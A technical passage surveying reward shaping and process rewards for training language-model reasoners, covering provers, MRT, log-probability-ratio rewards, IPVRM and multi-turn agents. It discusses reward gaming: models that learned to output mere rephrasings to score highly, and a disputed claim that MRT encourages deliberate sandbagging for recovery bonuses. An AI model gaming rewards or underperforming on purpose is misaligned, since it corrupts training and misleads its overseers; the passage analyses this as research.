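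The experiment by Singh and colleagues showed that full continuations take a lot of computation, so SHAPE makes the model answer immediately instead. Ai and colleagues limit each forced answer to 16 tokens and reuse the stored computation for the prefix, so training with eight segments per solution took only 1.17 times as much computation as training with one. Accuracy stopped improving beyond eight segments.

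A forced answer, however, measures the chance of success without further work. A model that has just found the right method but has not yet done the calculation may have a 0.9 chance of success if it continues and a 0.1 chance if it must answer immediately. The shaping theorem allows any potential, including either of these. But if the program credits each step only with the change in potential it produces, using the forced-answer estimate gives almost no credit for finding the method.

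### Progress as a different model would measure it

If the potential is the model's own chance of success, shaping can at most make the updates less noisy. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rewarding Progress* that adding the step-by-step changes in this chance to the outcome reward does not change the direction of the average policy gradient. If the changes have a weight of α, the gradient is 1 + α times as large. The researchers therefore used a separate policy, the prover, and gave each step an extra reward equal to the change in the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly.

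The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so in both cases its chance of success barely changes between steps. One family of provers makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the reward for the step is 0.25. With K = 32, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, so the reward is only 0.03. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

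In another experiment, the reward was a strong prover's chance of success rather than the change in that chance. The trained models produced only rephrasings of the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so each one scored highly, like the planning steps and headings in the experiments with summed PRM scores.

To avoid sampling throughout training, Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the changes in the prover's chance of success. With a small budget for the network's training data, collecting many different solutions and continuing each prefix only a few times worked better. With a larger budget, continuing each prefix more times to reduce the noise in its label worked better. For Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with these predictions gave accuracies more than 7 per cent higher than outcome rewards alone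 and needed about a sixth of the training samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both.

These gains come without policy invariance. Over a whole solution, the changes in the prover's chance of success telescope to the outcome minus its chance at the prompt, so the prover would drop out of a full return. The prover affects training only because the update credits each step with its own change and ignores later ones. A step that helps the prover but hurts the model can therefore earn positive credit, so the paper's theory requires that the two not disagree too much about which steps are good.

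### MRT: one bonus for the rest of the answer

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRT, the method SHAPE was compared with, in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They first measured how the chance of success changes as a model thinks. They cut the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and made the model answer at each cut. In texts with more than 40 of these segments, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell as the model went on. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers often did better.

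In the reinforcement learning version of MRT, the program samples the beginning of a solution and stops it at a random point. From there it samples one set of continuations that keep thinking and another that must answer at once. The second set gives the potential Φ(c) of the beginning, c. A continuation with outcome R then gets

R + α(R − Φ(c)).

For example, if α is 1, a correct continuation gets 1.9 when Φ(c) is 0.1 and 1.1 when Φ(c) is 0.9. A wrong continuation gets −0.1 and −0.9, respectively.

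Φ(c) is the same for every continuation of c, and the program does not update the model on c itself, so subtracting Φ(c) acts as a baseline. On average, the bonus only multiplies the outcome reward by 1 + α, so it can't by itself teach the model anything that the outcome reward would not. Unlike ordinary GRPO, MRT also trains from the middle of solutions. This difference may matter more than the bonus, but the main comparison with GRPO changes both at once.

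The improvements were small in absolute terms. On five mathematics benchmarks, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview averaged 54.5 per cent before further training, 55.0 with GRPO and 55.9 with MRT. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 44.9 before, 46.0 with GRPO and 47.1 with MRT. Qu and colleagues describe MRT's gains as two to three times those of GRPO, but the difference is about one percentage point. They also report that MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens for the same accuracy. In Ai and colleagues' comparison, MRT was more accurate than GRPO for only one of three models.

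### Does MRT reward a model for its own mistakes?

Ai and colleagues object that MRT encourages "sandbagging". In their description, each segment of a solution gets the outcome minus the potential at the start of that segment. A model could then deliberately enter a bad state and collect a large bonus for recovering from it. They also write that these bonuses telescope when summed.

The bonuses do not telescope. Over K segments they add up to

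K·R − [Φ(s₀) + Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{K−1})],

which contains the sum of all the prefix scores with a minus sign. The next table compares this total with the sum of the step changes for two correct solutions, with potential 1 at the end and no separate outcome reward. The first solution is the one from the opening example, and the second gets into trouble early and recovers only in its last segment.

| Potentials before the four segments | Sum of step changes | Sum of outcome minus potential |
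|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The objection would be right if a program added up these bonuses. The solution with more segments at a low potential would get a higher total, since each extra segment at a potential of 0.1 would add 0.9 to a correct answer's total.

MRT's reinforcement learning algorithm uses one random cut per problem and gives a single bonus to everything after it, so it has no bonuses to add up. The per-segment version that Ai and colleagues describe weights each segment's tokens by that segment's own bonus and doesn't add the bonuses together either. R − Φ(sₖ) is a return-to-go, the sum of all the step changes from segment k onward, so adding these values across segments would count the later changes repeatedly.

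Used as a weight, the bonus discourages sandbagging. Take a segment that lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. Its weight is R − 0.5, and since the model now succeeds one time in ten, the weight averages −0.4. The large bonus for a later recovery goes to the segment that achieves the recovery. (The average is −0.4 only if the potential is the chance of success when the model continues. With forced answers the numbers differ, but Φ(sₖ) is still a baseline that the segment can't influence.)

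As evidence of sandbagging, Ai and colleagues report how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. Under MRT, this frequency fluctuated and spiked late in training, while under SHAPE it declined steadily. But the potential can also fall because the estimate is noisy or because a real attempt fails. To demonstrate gaming, they would have to show that the segments that lowered the potential received positive credit on average.

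MRT does not penalise a bad step directly. In the opening example, step 2 lowered the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, yet its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 because the solution succeeded. The average weight approaches −0.1 only over many samples. The step change gives −0.1 immediately, so it is less noisy, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the potential after the step. This is the same trade-off as between λ = 1 and λ = 0 in GAE.

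### Log-probability ratios

A trained model can estimate the potential without any continuations. One method uses two copies of a language model, a fixed reference and a copy that learns from finished answers labelled correct or incorrect. Each token's reward is

β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference),

where β sets the scale. PRIME, a method that *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* uses as a comparison, trains language models on rewards of this kind. They need no labels for individual steps.

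Because logarithms turn products into sums, the running total of the token rewards is the log-ratio for the whole prefix. Training fits a logistic function of the final total to the label, so the running total serves as the level and each token's reward as the increment. Here is an example with three tokens and β = 1:

| Token | Trained copy | Reference | Token's reward | Running total | Running total as a probability |
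|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

Adding the token rewards gives 1.10, the score of the whole text. Adding the running totals would give 1.79 and count the first token three times. The token rewards measure changes in log-odds rather than probability, so they have no fixed upper limit. Their sum also differs between answers, so adding them to the outcome reward can change which answer is best unless the program subtracts the final total.

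*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* objects that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards. Rewards of 1.10, 0 and 0, or of 5, −5 and 1.10, would fit the label as well as those in the table. The individual rewards might therefore reflect formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

The objection is right about a single answer but too strong in general. A prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions, so its ratio equals the average ratio of those completions, weighted by their probabilities under the reference model. If completions with a ratio of 3 carry half the weight and completions with a ratio of 1 carry the other half, the prefix has a ratio of 2. Correct totals for all possible answers would therefore determine every running total. In practice, training includes only a few completions of most prefixes, so the constraint is weak.

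The measurements are also mixed. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, rewards of this kind trained on a small Qwen3 model scored 25.4, compared with 39.1 for the paper's proposed alternative. ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data, so reliance on formatting would be expected to fail there. But in a separate experiment on human preferences, described below, comparing running totals halfway through two responses identified the better one about three times in four.

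### Training every prefix on the final result

The alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains the score at every prefix, not only at the end. Each prefix of a correct answer gets the label 1, and each prefix of a wrong answer gets 0. The label doesn't indicate whether the prefix itself is right. If ten sampled answers share a prefix and four of them end correctly, the best-fitting prediction for that prefix is 0.4, the estimated chance of success. Every answer serves as a sampled continuation for each of its own prefixes, so no extra sampling is needed.

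Two details of the training keep IPVRM's score from being an exact probability. Training uses equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and pushes their scores apart by a margin. It also divides the running total by the number of tokens before fitting it to the label, while the policy update uses changes in the undivided total. If the divided score stays at 0.5 for a hundred tokens, the undivided total rises by 0.5 with each token even though the estimated chance of success has not changed, so filler in a promising solution would earn credit. The program standardises the changes across answers to the same prompt, which should remove much of this drift, and it keeps a separate reward for correctness.

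The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The method in the last column adds an update for likely tokens that the model did not generate, which is possible because the log-ratio scores every candidate next token at once.

| Model | Correctness only (GRPO) | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | IPVRM with unchosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
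| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

PRIME helped the Qwen models slightly and hurt the Llama models. The clearest test of prefix training keeps GRPO and changes only the reward model. On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM gave 16.3 per cent, while the log-ratio trained only on totals gave 13.3 per cent, which was lower than the result from rewarding correctness alone. On Llama-3.2-1B, the results from the two reward models differed by only 0.2 points.

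*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies the same idea to reward models trained on human preferences. Such a model normally learns to score only complete responses, and its outputs in the middle of a text are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two training penalties, one on the squared difference between each token's output and the final score, and one on the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. The mean is the prediction with the lowest average squared error, so if a prefix has three equally likely endings that score 1, 1 and 4, the best output for it is 2. The output at every token therefore becomes an estimate of the expected final score.

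A designer can reward the change in the estimated chance of success at each token, instead of the final score, without changing the best policy. Bahdanau and colleagues did the same with translation scores.

In one example, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered when the later numbers were right. Nikulkov also measured how often the score halfway through two responses was higher for the one people preferred. For a reward model built on Qwen3 32B, the extra penalties raised this from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5 per cent. A log-ratio model of the same size was less accurate on complete responses, at 82.6 per cent, but its halfway totals still favoured the preferred response 78.3 per cent of the time.

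A version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above 43.2 for the best log-ratio model in that comparison. A larger PRM trained with labels for every step scored 78.3. Outcome labels are cheap, but models trained on them are still much worse at finding errors. Nikulkov also found that the outputs only approximated expected final scores, with smaller errors for longer prefixes.

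### Remaining length as a potential

A potential can also measure how close the text is to its end. *Length Value Model* trains a network to predict −(1 − γⁿ) when n tokens remain. This value is close to −1 far from the end and rises to 0 at the end. Any finished text supplies the correct values, so the training needs no labels. Given only the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter version predicted the length of answers with an average error of 9.8 per cent for mathematics and 14.9 per cent for code.

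Suppose the potential is γ raised to the expected number of remaining tokens, with γ = 0.999 in both the potential and the shaping reward. A token that brings the text one token closer to its predicted end then earns exactly 0, while a token that cuts the expected remainder from 1,000 tokens to 500 earns about 0.24. A wrong answer near its end has as high a potential as a correct one, so this potential measures how close the text is to finishing, not how likely it is to succeed.

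The paper specifies a frozen potential, a terminal value of zero and the same discount in the shaping reward and the return. The last condition is easy to miss because training on text usually has no discount in the return. If the designer kept a discount of 0.999 in the shaping reward alone, an answer that went as predicted would earn 0.001 per token. A 5,000-token answer would earn 5 points, more than the reward for being correct, even though the potential was supposed to mark progress towards the end. With an undiscounted return, the shaping reward would need a discount of 1, although the potential's formula can keep its own γ. The paper does not test the proposal in reinforcement learning.

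### Estimates that fall behind the model

The chance of success depends on which model continues the text. A prefix with a 0.4 chance today may have a 0.7 chance after the model is trained further. The rewards for an answer still telescope if one version of the estimator scores all its prefixes, as explained in the section on changing potentials. An outdated estimator does more harm when each step gets credit only for its own change in the estimate. Suppose a model used to fail at long division, so steps that avoided it raised the estimated chance of success. With an outdated estimator, those steps still earn credit after the model has learned long division.

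IPVRM therefore keeps learning from the model's recent answers during training. Most answers to an easy problem are correct, which would teach it little about failure, so it gives more weight to whichever result is rarer. On a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time, a correct answer has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9.

Frozen estimators have also worked. The model in training overtook Setlur and colleagues' provers within a few updates, yet the provers' fixed predictions continued to help. The researchers expected an updated prover to do better but did not test one. Nikulkov found that a frozen reward model could also serve as the critic in PPO. Using one model for both cut peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per update by 19 per cent, without reducing the trained model's quality.

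### Agents that work over many turns

An agent that searches, runs code or calls tools chooses what information it will see next, so an action can be valuable long before it improves the answer. Suppose an agent can guess correctly half the time and has room for either one long query or two short ones. The long query raises its chance of success to 0.7. The first short query leaves the chance at 0.5, but the second then raises it to 0.9. If the potential is the chance of answering correctly *now*, and each action is rewarded only for the change it makes immediately, the long query earns 0.2 and the first short one earns 0, so the agent learns the worse plan. If the agent instead learns from the total reward over the episode, the two short queries earn 0.4 and it learns the better plan.

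Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the same conditions for such agents, matching discounts and a potential of zero after the last turn. The potential can depend on the whole history of actions and results, provided that it is bounded. With a single outcome reward at turn H and discount β, the value of an action at turn t is then

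shaped Q\* = βᴴ⁻ᵗ × original Q\* − Φ(history).

Neither the factor nor the subtracted potential depends on the action, so the best action stays the same.

They tested this in a small game whose best strategy they could calculate. An agent has to guess a hidden target. It can first call tools that give unreliable evidence, but each call carries a penalty. They trained transformers with different rewards and compared their choices with those of several known strategies. Training on the outcome led to choices closest to the best strategy, which plans all remaining calls. A reward for immediate progress led to choices closest to a strategy that looks only one call ahead. Potential-based shaping again led to choices closest to the best strategy, even after they slightly disturbed the individual rewards in a way that preserved the best actions.

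Wu and colleagues also found the contrast between outcome and immediate rewards when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same game in ordinary language. The game supplies exact probabilities for every tool, and the researchers caution that the results do not show how shaping would perform when a learned verifier makes errors.

Another set of runs varied how much of the later progress each action was credited with. A credit discount of 0 counted only the immediate change, and 1 counted all later changes in full, so the sum telescoped. In situations where the two strategies disagree, the trained agents switched from the short-sighted choice to the full plan at a discount between 0.5 and 0.7. The reward still favoured some wrong actions until the discount reached a value between 0.9 and 0.95.
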